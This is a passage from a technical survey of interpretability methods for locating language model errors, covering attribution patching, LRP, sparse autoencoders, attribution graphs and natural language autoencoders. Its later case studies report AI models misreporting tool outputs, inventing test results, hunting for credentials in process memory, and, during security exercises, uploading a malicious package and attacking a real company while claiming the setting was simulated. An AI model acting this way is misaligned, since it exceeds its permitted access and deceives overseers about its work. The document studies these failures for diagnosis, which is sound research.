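Multiplying activations by their ordinary gradients can give scores that do not add up to the output. For example, if a component multiplies two activations, 2 and 3, its output is 6. The gradient for each activation is the other's value, so each gets a score of 6, and the total is 12. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) halves the gradient at such a step, so each activation gets 3.

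As this example suggests, researchers can implement LRP as an ordinary backward pass with a few changed rules. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it as

relevance = activation × modified gradient

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) puts the modified gradient into the attribution patching formula. The backward pass treats some quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the factor that rescales the residual stream. For a neuron's activation function, it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope. For min(a, 1) at a = 3, that ratio is 1/3, so the estimated effect of replacing 3 with 0 is −3 × 1/3 = −1, which is correct and requires only one backward pass.

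This works because 0 is the point from which LRP measures contributions. For other replacements, the result can be wrong:

| Change in activation | True change in min(a, 1) | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients | LRP rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 to 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

In real models, the changed rules helped most where attribution patching is weakest. Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and their own method with real patches on 100 pairs of sentences with swapped names. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for their method. The gains were also clear for the residual stream but smaller for attention outputs. When they applied their method to features found by sparse autoencoders, it produced circuits about as faithful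 as those from integrated gradients with ten points. However, the researcher has to choose suitable rules for each type of network.

A head may cause an error by attending to "cabinets" instead of "key", but a rule that treats attention weights as constants gives no credit to the components that set them. *AttnLRP* extends LRP to attention layers and also passes relevance through the softmax, using a Taylor expansion, so this step again relies on the ordinary gradient. It scores both inputs and internal components with about as much computation as one backward pass.

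*HiLRP* (2026) reports that AttnLRP's rule conserved only 29% of the total relevance in tests on image models, compared with 82% when the attention weights were held constant. But AttnLRP was better at picking out the relevant part of the image in one of these models, so conserving more relevance does not guarantee that the scores will identify the right place.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

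Researchers have usually tested each of these methods on tasks they chose themselves. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues compares the methods on four tasks: completing sentences that mention two names, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions that contain their own answer, and school science questions. Its five models are Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, GPT-2 Small, and the small network trained to contain a known circuit.

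In the half of the benchmark that concerns circuits, each method ranks the connections, and the researchers build circuits of increasing size from the top of the ranking. They give everything outside a circuit its activations from the partner prompt and calculate

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

where each term is a logit difference. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. Two scores then summarise the values over all sizes. The performance ratio is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, so it rewards circuits that do better than the model. The distance is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalises them.

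Suppose a model contains heads that push its output away from the right answer. Leaving them out might raise faithfulness to 1.3, which improves the performance ratio but adds 0.3 to the distance at that size. The distance is more useful for diagnosing errors because it does not reward leaving such heads out.

For the known circuit, the score is the probability that a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. The table gives this score and averages over the 11 combinations of language model and task. The performance ratios come from a later test on hidden data, reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). All methods used partner prompts for the replacement activations.

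| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Distance (lower is better) | Performance ratio (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, mixing inputs | 0.71 | 0.07 | 1.56 |
| EAP-IG, mixing activations | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.30 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.72 | – |

Mueller and colleagues name EAP-IG with mixed inputs as the best method overall. It beats plain EAP by a wide margin on the performance ratio but by only 0.01 on distance. On the harder science questions, plain EAP had the smaller distance (0.18 against 0.22). The version that mixes activations layer by layer recovered the known circuit best, but it needs more runs in deeper models. Whole components scored poorly partly because including one brings in all its outgoing connections, so the result is weak evidence of how well attribution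 patching ranks heads.

An estimate that closely matches activation patching can still give a poor circuit, because patching itself did not always perform best. Patching connections one at a time, which the other methods approximate, gave a distance of 0.02 for the two-name task in GPT-2, but 0.49 in Qwen. On the known circuit it scored 0.28, worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues could only run this method on fewer examples, which may explain part of the result. Testing connections individually also doesn't show how they act together.

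Three teams submitted eight new methods for finding circuits to Arad and colleagues' shared task. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues combined the scores of several existing methods. On the two-name task in GPT-2, their best combination reached a performance ratio of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with mixed inputs and 2.30 for real patches.

Another team left out connections whose scores were positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another. This gave distances of 0.01 to 0.04 on the two-name task in all four language models, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG with mixed inputs. Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the measure.

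The other half of the benchmark tests whether researchers can locate a single concept, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Methods could use neurons, trained directions, or features from sparse autoencoders. When Gemma-2 answered the easier science questions, swapping the position between two prompts had the predicted effect 76% of the time with trained directions, 63% with selected neurons and 54% with selected features, averaged over layers. No method did better than chance at locating the carried 1 when Gemma-2 added two-digit numbers.

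## Locating errors in neurons and learned features

Activation patching can show that an error depended on one attention head or MLP block, but such a component usually does several things. For example, the four heads that steer the name movers in GPT-2 small carry information about which name is repeated and where it appears. MLP blocks are even coarser, since each of the 32 blocks in Llama 3.1 8B contains 14,336 neurons, and tracing an error to one block leaves thousands of possible causes. Researchers get a more specific answer by testing individual neurons or by training a second network that breaks activations down into features.

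### Neurons and the numbers 9.8 and 9.11

In 2024, language models often ranked 9.8 below 9.11. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, investigated this error in Llama 3.1 8B with a tool called Monitor. The tool shows which neurons were active during an answer, groups them by topic and lets the user switch them off. Steinhardt's *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* lists the error among several puzzling behaviours the laboratory studied this way.

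Grouping neurons by topic requires a description of each one. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to write these descriptions and applied it to all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. By automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

Among the neurons active during the error, Monitor showed one group related to Bible verses and another related to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 9/11 comes after 9/8 in the calendar, so either association could lead the model to treat 9.11 as larger than 9.8. When the Transluce researchers removed the contribution of the Bible-verse neurons, the model's accuracy on such comparisons rose by 21 percentage points.

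The gain is evidence that these neurons contributed to the errors, but it doesn't show that the model mistook decimals for Bible verses. This kind of description summarises the text that activates a neuron most strongly. A neuron that responds to any two numbers separated by a punctuation mark might get the label "Bible verses" only because Bible references contain many such pairs. Telling these explanations apart would require testing the neurons on other text with the same format, such as software version numbers. Comparing the gain with the effect of removing an equally large and active group of other neurons would also help. The gain is an average over many comparisons, so it doesn't show how much the neurons mattered for 9.8 and 9.11 in particular.

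### What a sparse autoencoder does

Neurons are awkward units for this purpose because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a direction in activation space and lets the directions overlap. Two neurons could represent three concepts in this way:

| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
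|---|---|---|
| Decimal number | 1 | 0 |
| Date | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Bible verse | −0.5 | −0.87 |

When this network represents a date with strength 2, the activation is (−1, 1.74). The first neuron alone does not identify the concept, because a Bible verse would also set it to −1. But anyone who knows the three directions can recover the concept by taking the dot product of the activation with each direction and setting negative results to zero. After rounding, this gives 0 for decimal number, 2 for date and 0 for Bible verse.

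The directions interfere with each other when several concepts are active together. If the network represents a decimal number and a date, both with strength 2, the same calculation gives only 1 for each. The method therefore works best when few concepts are active at once, which is what "sparse" means.

In a real network, nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns them from a large collection of activations. It first converts an activation a into a list of feature activations f, and then tries to rebuild a from them:

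f = max(0, Ea + c)

reconstruction = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the directions, the matrix E and the offsets b and c to minimise

(distance between a and its reconstruction)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then label a feature by examining the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens whose logits the feature's direction raises.

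An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, and any analysis built on its features will miss whatever the SAE leaves out. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that these gaps are unpredictable and that features can be difficult to interpret. An SAE feature is a more specific unit than a layer, but its label is open to the same doubts as a neuron's description.

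### Ranking features by their effect on a bad answer

OpenAI typically uses an SAE with 2 million features, far too many to test one by one. Its researchers used to narrow them down by comparing a model before and after harmful fine-tuning and picking the features whose activations differed most. But a feature can change a great deal without causing the bad behaviour, and the method requires two closely related models. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, replaced this step with latent attribution, which needs only the model that misbehaves. ("Latent" is another word for an SAE feature.)

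They start with a prompt that sometimes leads to a bad answer and sometimes to a good one, and sample one of each. For the bad answer, they estimate how much its log-loss would rise if a feature took its average value in the prompt. The log-loss is minus the logarithm of the answer's probability, so a rise means that the answer becomes less likely. With a first-order approximation, the estimate for one feature at one token is

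attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation at that token, ā is the average activation over many prompts, d is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient of the log-loss with respect to a. This is the attribution patching formula with the average activation ā as the replacement value. A feature gets a high score if it is more active than usual and its activity makes the answer more likely.

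The researchers then calculate the same quantity for the good answer and subtract it from the bad answer's. If a feature is 3 above its average, and g · d is −0.5 for the bad answer and −0.4 for the good one, the attributions are 1.5 and 1.2, and the difference is 0.3. A feature that only helps the model write grammatical English would have about the same attribution for both answers, so the subtraction removes it. The researchers average the differences over all tokens of the prompt and over many pairs of answers.

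Because both answers follow the same prompt, only the gradients in the formula differ. The method therefore estimates which features of the prompt made the bad answer more likely than the good one. It can't explain why the model gave the bad answer on one occasion and the good answer on another, since the same features were active both times.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing also distinguish attribution from the gradient alone. The gradient finds features that could push the model towards an answer, even if they are inactive in the prompt. Attribution multiplies the gradient by the feature's activity, so it is better suited to finding what caused the answer. For the same reason, they recommend using answers that the model itself wrote.

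The formula simplifies the SAE's computation by taking the dot product of the activation with a feature's direction and leaving out the step that determines whether the feature is active. In the example with two neurons, a date has a dot product of −1 with the direction for decimal numbers, although the SAE would set that feature to zero. The formula can therefore spread one feature's credit across others whose directions overlap with it.

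### Two case studies with one leading feature

The first case was a model that OpenAI researchers had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. It had also begun to misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of answers and selected the 100 features with the largest differences in attribution. Many of these features had directions close to those of tokens such as "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy". The second case, for which they used 148 pairs, was a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

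The researchers tested each feature separately by steering with it. Subtracting a feature's direction from the misaligned model's activations should reduce the bad behaviour if the feature contributes to it, and adding the direction to a separate, well-behaved model should produce the behaviour. GPT-5 graded the answers in the subtraction test. In both tests, the top 100 features ranked by attribution included more that had an effect, and had a larger average effect, than the top 100 ranked by the difference in activation between the two models.

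This test is much stronger evidence than a plausible set of labels, because the researchers sampled new answers instead of relying on the approximation that had selected the features. But it mainly supports the ranking of the features. Many of them changed the behaviour when steered, so no single feature is clearly the cause.

The same feature ranked first in both cases. It also had the strongest effect of any feature tested when added to a well-behaved model, raising misaligned behaviour by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Political arguments and emotional public commentary activated it most, and steering with it produced aggressive, inflammatory writing. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature.

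Surprisingly, the same feature ranks first for two very different faults. The attribution scores come from the prompt, before the model had written the bad answer, so the feature's activity there could not have been a reaction to that answer. The steering results also show that the feature is sufficient to produce both behaviours in models that otherwise behave well.

The two faults may have different causes even though they share a feature. A direction that makes almost any text more extreme, for example, could produce violent advice in one setting and excessive agreement in another. The figures of 53% and 40% come from adding the feature, which tests whether it is sufficient to produce the failures. To test whether it is necessary, researchers would suppress the feature in each misaligned model and count how many bad answers remain. The strength of steering also matters, because pushing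 an activation beyond its usual range can change behaviour in ways that the original prompt never did, as with the probe directions that Zavattari and colleagues tested.

### How an attribution graph works

Ranking features leaves out how they influenced each other. An attribution graph adds these connections, tracing an answer from the input tokens through intermediate features to the output. Anthropic introduced the method in its work on circuit tracing. In its basic form, it has five steps:

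1. Train features that reproduce what the MLP blocks compute. An ordinary SAE only redescribes an activation, while these features read the input of a block and predict its output, so they can stand in for it.
2. Run the model on the prompt and record which features are active at each token. Add an error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce, so that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the model.
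3. Hold the attention weights, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, at their values from this run. The direct effect of one feature on another is now linear.
4. Calculate the strength of every connection by following gradients backwards from each feature and from the output:

connection strength = activity of the earlier feature × its direct effect on the later one per unit of activity

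5. Remove the nodes and connections that contribute little.

The full graph can contain thousands of nodes, so the researchers finish by pruning it, which largely determines what a reader sees. For every node, they first convert the absolute strengths of its incoming connections into shares that add up to 100%. If an output receives 6 from feature A, 3 from feature B and 1 from an error term, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. If feature C supplies half of A's input, C has an indirect share of 30% through A, even if it has no direct connection to the output. A node's total influence is the sum of its shares over all routes. The researchers then keep just enough of the most influential nodes to account for a chosen proportion of the total, such as 80%, and prune the connections in a similar way. They usually also group features with similar meanings by hand.

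Each of these steps can hide part of an error. Pruning may remove many weak influences that matter together. Large error terms mean the features don't capture part of the computation. Like LRP with constant attention weights, the basic method can't show why a head attended to a particular position. An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis about the mechanism, and the most direct way to test it is to suppress or change the features in the real model.

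### A tool result that Claude misreported

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case in which a graph changed the diagnosis of an error. Automated tests had shown that the model sometimes misreported a software tool's output when the result was surprising. In one test, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, and the model claimed that the tool had returned 491. In the version that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, the model had instructions to report results accurately, and the prompt presented tool outputs as hidden from the user.

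The first SAE features the researchers found were related to software bugs and deception, which raised the possibility that the model was misleading the user on purpose. The attribution graph suggested instead that the model had already worked out an answer while reading the problem, before it called the tool. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active at the problem, and one for numbers ending in 92 was active at the tool's result. When the model wrote its reply, attention carried information from both places, but the earlier answer had more influence.

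The researchers built the graph using crosscoders, relatives of SAEs whose features span several layers. The graph locates the error fairly precisely, showing that the wrong source outweighed the right one when the model wrote the number. Suppressing the "ends in 91" feature would test this. If the model then reported 492, that would confirm that its original answer depended on the feature.

Deception features were nevertheless active, mainly after the model had written "491". The researchers also used an activation oracle, a copy of the model fine-tuned to describe activations in words. At the token after "491", the oracle's description included "the assistant is about to complete a deceptive response". When the researchers let the model continue the conversation in the user's place, it wrote replies such as "hmm, are you sure?"

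Activity after "491" cannot have caused the model to write "491". Anthropic concludes that the model copied its earlier answer and then represented the report as misleading. Planned deception is therefore a poor explanation for the number, although the report was still inaccurate. The graph for the number does not explain why the model then continued without correcting itself.

A researcher who stopped at the first list of features would probably have reached the wrong conclusion. The deception features were real, and their labels may have been accurate, but they represented the situation after the error. A feature that is active during a failing run is only a candidate cause until someone checks when it was active and whether the output depended on it.

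### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a person wrote in English that their mother was sleeping in the next room while they drank vodka at 3 a.m., and the model replied in Russian. An SAE feature for Russia became active before the word "vodka", at "next", and the activation oracle's output there also mentioned Russian. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so "vodka" was not needed to trigger the switch.

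The researchers examined five such transcripts, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In all five, the oracle's descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model wrote in it. They almost never mentioned other foreign languages, so the oracle was not naming languages at random.

The representation often appeared before any plausible clue, so the researchers suspected the training data. They guessed that some examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. Training on these pairs would teach a model to detect faint signs of a foreign speaker and answer in that speaker's language. The researchers later found pairs like this in the training data.

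This case goes further than most because locating the fault led to a correct prediction about something outside the network. Finding the data is strong circumstantial evidence, but the decisive experiment would be to retrain the model without those examples and see whether the fault disappears.

### Descriptions of activations in words

Features and graphs don't "speak for themselves", as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) puts it, and interpreting them takes expertise. In 2026, Anthropic therefore came to rely on tools that produce text. The activation oracle of the Opus 4.6 investigation was an early form of what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call a natural language autoencoder (NLA). It consists of two language models. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both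 for accurate reconstructions, which the researchers measure by

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, while always guessing the average activation would score 0. The NLAs they evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The score does not require a description to be true, and the descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model has read. The researchers found that the descriptions got general themes right more often than specific details. For example, a description might correctly identify a passage about Korean historical records but name a source that the passage never mentions. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. These checks cover only statements about the text, because no one can look up what a model "believes".

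For the misreported tool result, the NLA descriptions agreed with the graph. Both indicated that the model had worked out an answer in advance, and references to deception appeared only after it had misreported the number. This agreement is useful because the graph is a separate method. The NLA also agreed with the system card's activation oracle, but that adds little because the two are versions of the same technique.

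An NLA also allows a causal test. In one experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the system prompt, it always chose an odd one. The reward appeared most clearly in the NLA descriptions at a single token, the bracket that closed the tag around the code.

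The researchers edited the descriptions at that token so that even numbers led to a penalty instead of a reward. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, took the difference, and added it to the model's activations at the same token. The model then chose odd numbers much more often, and this edit worked better than adding a random vector. The edit never stopped the model from answering with a number.

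This is good evidence that information at that token can control the error. The edit contained no reference to odd numbers or any particular answer, so it is unlikely to have worked simply by promoting certain words. But the researchers chose how strongly to apply it, and they note that the model's behaviour on this prompt was brittle. In an earlier experiment, their attempt to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" succeeded only about half the time.

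### Destructive actions in coding sessions

You can't tell from a feature's label whether the feature encourages or prevents the behaviour described. For the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic investigated coding sessions in which early versions of the model took drastic steps that no one had authorised. In one, the model lacked the credentials to sign a code change. After the user objected that it had managed before, the model searched the file system for access tokens and finally tried to extract them from a running program's memory.

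A feature related to security risks activated when the model first inspected the running program and grew stronger during the memory search. Other active features were related to persisting after failure and trying a fallback method. The researchers speculated that the drive to complete the task had outweighed the model's assessment of the risk. For this session, that remained a guess based on which features were active together.

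They therefore tested causes on a larger set of destructive actions, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. They cut real transcripts off just before the action, then let the model continue many times while steering it with different directions, to see how often it still took the action. Some directions came from SAE features. Others represented emotions or personality traits and came from comparing activations on contrasting texts.

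In some contexts, features related to breaking rules made the destructive action more likely. In others they made it less likely, apparently because they drew attention to the violation and led the model to hesitate or refuse. Directions for positive emotions became more active before destructive actions, and adding them made those actions more likely. Adding directions for negative emotions or for careful, systematic thinking made destructive actions less likely.

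Without the steering experiments, a reader of the transcripts might have blamed the features with the most alarming labels and suppressed them, which in some contexts would have made the behaviour worse. The experiments also suggest that the model was less likely to act destructively when it deliberated first, and that the most relevant directions for changing its behaviour were those that encouraged or discouraged deliberation.

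### Readouts without a causal test

By September 2026, Anthropic had automated much of this work. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, a Claude-based investigator examined transcripts flagged by monitoring systems. The investigator used an NLA to look for places where the model's activations differed from or went beyond what the model had written. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed them. The activations came from an early snapshot of the model.

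In one transcript, a model with no means of running code rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and claimed that one version had won decisively "in my runs". According to the NLA descriptions at those tokens, the model had never run the test and was inventing the result. This locates a representation of the fabrication as the model wrote it. Human review can confirm that the description fits the transcript, but not that the representation helped produce the false claim. The transcript shows that no test took place, so the NLA may have been describing a fact about the context.

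The investigator also found cases in which a harmful action seemed to be determined before the model wrote out its reasoning about whether to take it. If so, editing that reasoning should have little effect on the action, which researchers could test by letting the model continue from the edited text.

### The investigation of the cybersecurity incidents

In the same month, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real. The researchers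 wanted to know whether its activations matched what it wrote.

The researchers used an NLA and a second tool, the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. At 234 actions, the model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. The template lens showed signs of words like "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often in sentences that called the environment simulated (11.6% of token positions) than in similar control sentences (8.2%).

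Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubts, which seems right. NLA outputs are false often enough that the 19% figure means little without knowing how often an NLA would label a simulated session "real". The template lens test did have a control, but the difference was only 3.4 percentage points.

The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model about its situation. In 2,430 answers, the model described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. For 103 of these (4%), the NLA produced stable descriptions of rationalisation, such as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic notes a possible harmless explanation, which is that the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation and the NLA may only have described that text.

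A second incident involved an unreleased research model. In 210 answers, the model wrote that it would stop if its target were real but then continued with the task. Ten of these answers showed the same signal. The researchers found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. The comparison is useful, but a signal that appears in about 5% of cases could easily be absent from a small control group by chance.

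The researchers got stronger causal evidence by editing the transcripts at selected points, letting the models continue, and counting how often they took the harmful action. Adding evidence that the internet was real, just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, raised the share of continuations in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. Yet it acted outside its permitted environment about 45% of the time, as often as before, so its stated belief in a simulation was not enough to explain the action. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, and even then the model looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of continuations.

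Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of continuations when a reminder of the permitted scope came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The researchers suspect that the model's recent actions make it more likely to continue.

The same method found a different trigger in Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In the unedited transcript, the model took some action against the company's system in about 69% of continuations. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business lowered the figure only to about 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and almost all of the remaining actions only read data. A direct message prohibiting access reduced it to zero. The attack therefore depended much more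 on the model assuming it had permission than on confusion about whether the company was real.

These experiments locate causes in the input, not in neurons or features. They are also limited because the edited text may look artificial and the earlier part of each transcript already contains the model's harmful behaviour. But unlike the NLA readings, they measure how changing a suspected cause affects the action.

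Anthropic also searched the training process for the source of what it calls biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in ways that justify continuing. It found milder examples in training, but they did not become more common as training progressed. In a separate experiment, researchers resumed training Mythos 5 from a midway checkpoint, with more exercises that reward appropriate restraint. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The lack of these additional exercises probably contributed to the fault, but Anthropic did not identify a single root cause.

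## What localisation has found in sets of language model errors

The errors about 9.8 and 9.11 and the misreported tool result were single cases that researchers picked because they were puzzling. Such cases show that localisation can work, but not how often. To estimate how often it works, researchers have to collect failures, then apply one method to all of them and count how many it explains. The count depends on which failures they leave out, what they accept as a location and how they check it.

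### From 926 failures to about 196

Tan and colleagues collected 926 failures on four benchmarks, all from small Qwen3 models.

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters of the model | Failures | Usable share | Usable failures (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow instructions on form and content | 0.6 billion | 265 | 20.8% | 55 |
| GAIA2 | Complete tasks with software tools | 4 billion | 300 | 17.0% | 51 |
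| MATH | Solve mathematics problems | 0.6 billion | 91 | 40.7% | 37 |
| EvalPlus | Write short programs | 0.6 billion | 270 | 19.6% | 53 |

A usable failure needed a clear first wrong token, a contrast token that led to a correct answer, and a logit for the wrong token more than 1 above the contrast token's. A gap of that size makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable. Smaller gaps can come from rounding, since running the same model at a different numerical precision can shift a logit by about 0.5.

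Most exclusions happened because nobody could find a suitable contrast token. This removed about two thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2 and more than a third on MATH and EvalPlus. On EvalPlus, another 43% had no identifiable first wrong token. (The published exclusions don't add up exactly to the usable shares, so these figures are approximate.)

This selection limits the share of failures that the method can explain. On IFEval, it could have explained at most a fifth of all failures, even if it had succeeded on every usable one. The selection also kept only failures in which a single token made the difference, and these are probably the easiest to locate.

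### What the scores explained

The researchers used AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, to assign each input token a share of the logit difference between the wrong token and the contrast token. Input tokens with positive scores supported the wrong token, and those with negative scores supported the contrast token. If these scores didn't explain the error, the researchers looked at an attribution graph whose nodes were the residual stream states at each layer and position. They classified each failure as evident from the input scores, evident only from the graph, or evident from neither.

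The input scores alone explained most of the usable failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. On MATH, a substantial share remained unexplained even with the graph. A closer analysis of 57 failures from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH found that 34 were evident from the input scores, which gives a rough idea of the proportion.

One of the unexplained cases shows why mathematics is harder. After "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4", the model next wrote "0" instead of "1". The problem was in the calculation, so scores for the input tokens help little. A graph of whole residual-stream states is too coarse to show how the model calculated the power, so Tan and colleagues suggest tracing individual neurons instead.

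Among the explained failures, the most common pattern on every benchmark was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant token, such as "commas" in an instruction not to use any. In a sample of 20 IFEval failures, the model made only this error in 14, only gave too much weight to an irrelevant token in one, and made both errors in five.

Errors from giving too much weight to irrelevant tokens were more common in code and agent tasks. In one programming task, the model had to write code to find the even digits between two numbers. The numbers could come in either order, so the loop had to start from the smaller one. The model wrote "range(a" instead of "range(min", and an earlier "(a" contributed strongly to the mistake. In a version of the model with 8 billion parameters, the same token contributed much less.

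### Following one error through the layers

One IFEval prompt asked for two names for a tonic, each in double angle brackets. It continued, "First repeat the request above word for word", with the answer to follow. The model copied the request correctly. It should then have written `<<`, but it wrote "First", whose logit was 5.25 higher.

The input scores showed that the word "First" in the prompt strongly supported the error, while `<<` and "brackets" opposed it. According to the graph, the influence of "First" and of `<<` grew at similar rates in the early layers. At layer 16, the score of `<<` jumped from 6.72 to 14.0 in size and overtook that of "First", partly because of information from "brackets such as". "First" then made further large contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23, while `<<` made two, at layers 22 and 24, and "First" ended with the greater influence.

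There may be a simpler explanation than this detailed account of the competition. "First" is the next word in the prompt after the request, so the model may just have carried on copying. Induction heads, which copy repeated text, would produce exactly this error, so ablating them would be a good test. The graph can't show whether they caused it because its nodes are whole states of the residual stream rather than individual heads.

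### How well the explanations hold up

Deciding whether a token received "too little" weight takes judgement. When two annotators first sorted the failures into the three groups, they agreed on 71% of cases from IFEval, 50% from MATH and 47% from EvalPlus. They agreed on 39% to 58% of cases about whether the fault was too little weight, too much weight or both. With three categories, annotators who chose at random would agree about a third of the time. After discussing their definitions, the annotators agreed on the group in 88% of 34 cases and on the type of fault in 83% of 24 cases, but Tan and colleagues report these later figures only for EvalPlus.

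The researchers also tested the input scores by masking the highest-scoring input tokens in 60 randomly chosen failures until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. They had to mask 1.7 tokens on average and succeeded every time. When they ranked the tokens by ordinary gradients instead, they had to mask 3.7 on average and succeeded in 96.7% of cases.

So the scores identify words that the error depended on. However, the test counts any change of first choice as a success, even if the new token is also wrong. The test also succeeded on all 60 failures, which came from all four benchmarks, even though many of the MATH failures had no explanation, so one can evidently remove an error without understanding it.

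Larger Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, corrected most of the IFEval failures, and in these models the instruction's words counted more clearly against the wrong token. The researchers conclude that larger models improve for the right reasons. But the scores are a breakdown of the logit difference, so they have to move roughly in this direction whenever a model starts to prefer the right token. The change in the instruction's own score, from slightly unhelpful to clearly helpful, is more informative.

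None of these checks tested a location inside the network. In the 23 failures that weren't evident from the input scores, the contributions to the final position typically changed most sharply between layers 20 and 26 of 28. The researchers therefore suggest repairing the last six to eight layers, but did not try this.

### Wrong signs in mathematics

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) did test late layers, and found that they were a less useful location than they seemed. It uses 1,528 solutions in which a model wrote one wrong plus or minus sign and made no other mistake. In one long calculation, Qwen-2.5-72B got every product right but wrote a minus instead of a plus, so its answer was 323 instead of 83. The errors came from five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters that were computing determinants of 4×4 matrices or integrating by parts.

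The researchers used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream into logits after every layer, to find where the written sign had its largest lead over the other sign. They counted only errors in which the final lead was at least 2 logits. For every combination of model and task, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70% to 100% of these errors. On closer inspection, the model had settled on the wrong sign early in only 26 of 703 cases.

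This is a very high rate of localisation compared with most collections, but correct signs also peaked late, except those that one model, Gemma, wrote in determinants. Signs in simple subtractions, which the models almost always got right, peaked late too. Models write signs of any kind in their late layers, so a late peak doesn't distinguish an error from a correct answer. The late layers in Tan and colleagues' graphs may have the same explanation.

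Agarwal and colleagues then subtracted a "minus" direction from the activations at selected late layers. On new cases, not used to choose the layers or the direction, this flipped between 4% and 93% of the minus signs that the models had written wrongly. The 93% was 13 of 14 errors by Llama-3.3-70B. Subtracting a random direction of the same size flipped one case in 923 across the whole experiment, so the effect was specific to the "minus" direction. Phi-4 had the most consistently late errors of the five models (97% and 100% on the two tasks), yet the intervention flipped only about 4% of them. The researchers had predicted that the intervention would work poorly on Phi-4.

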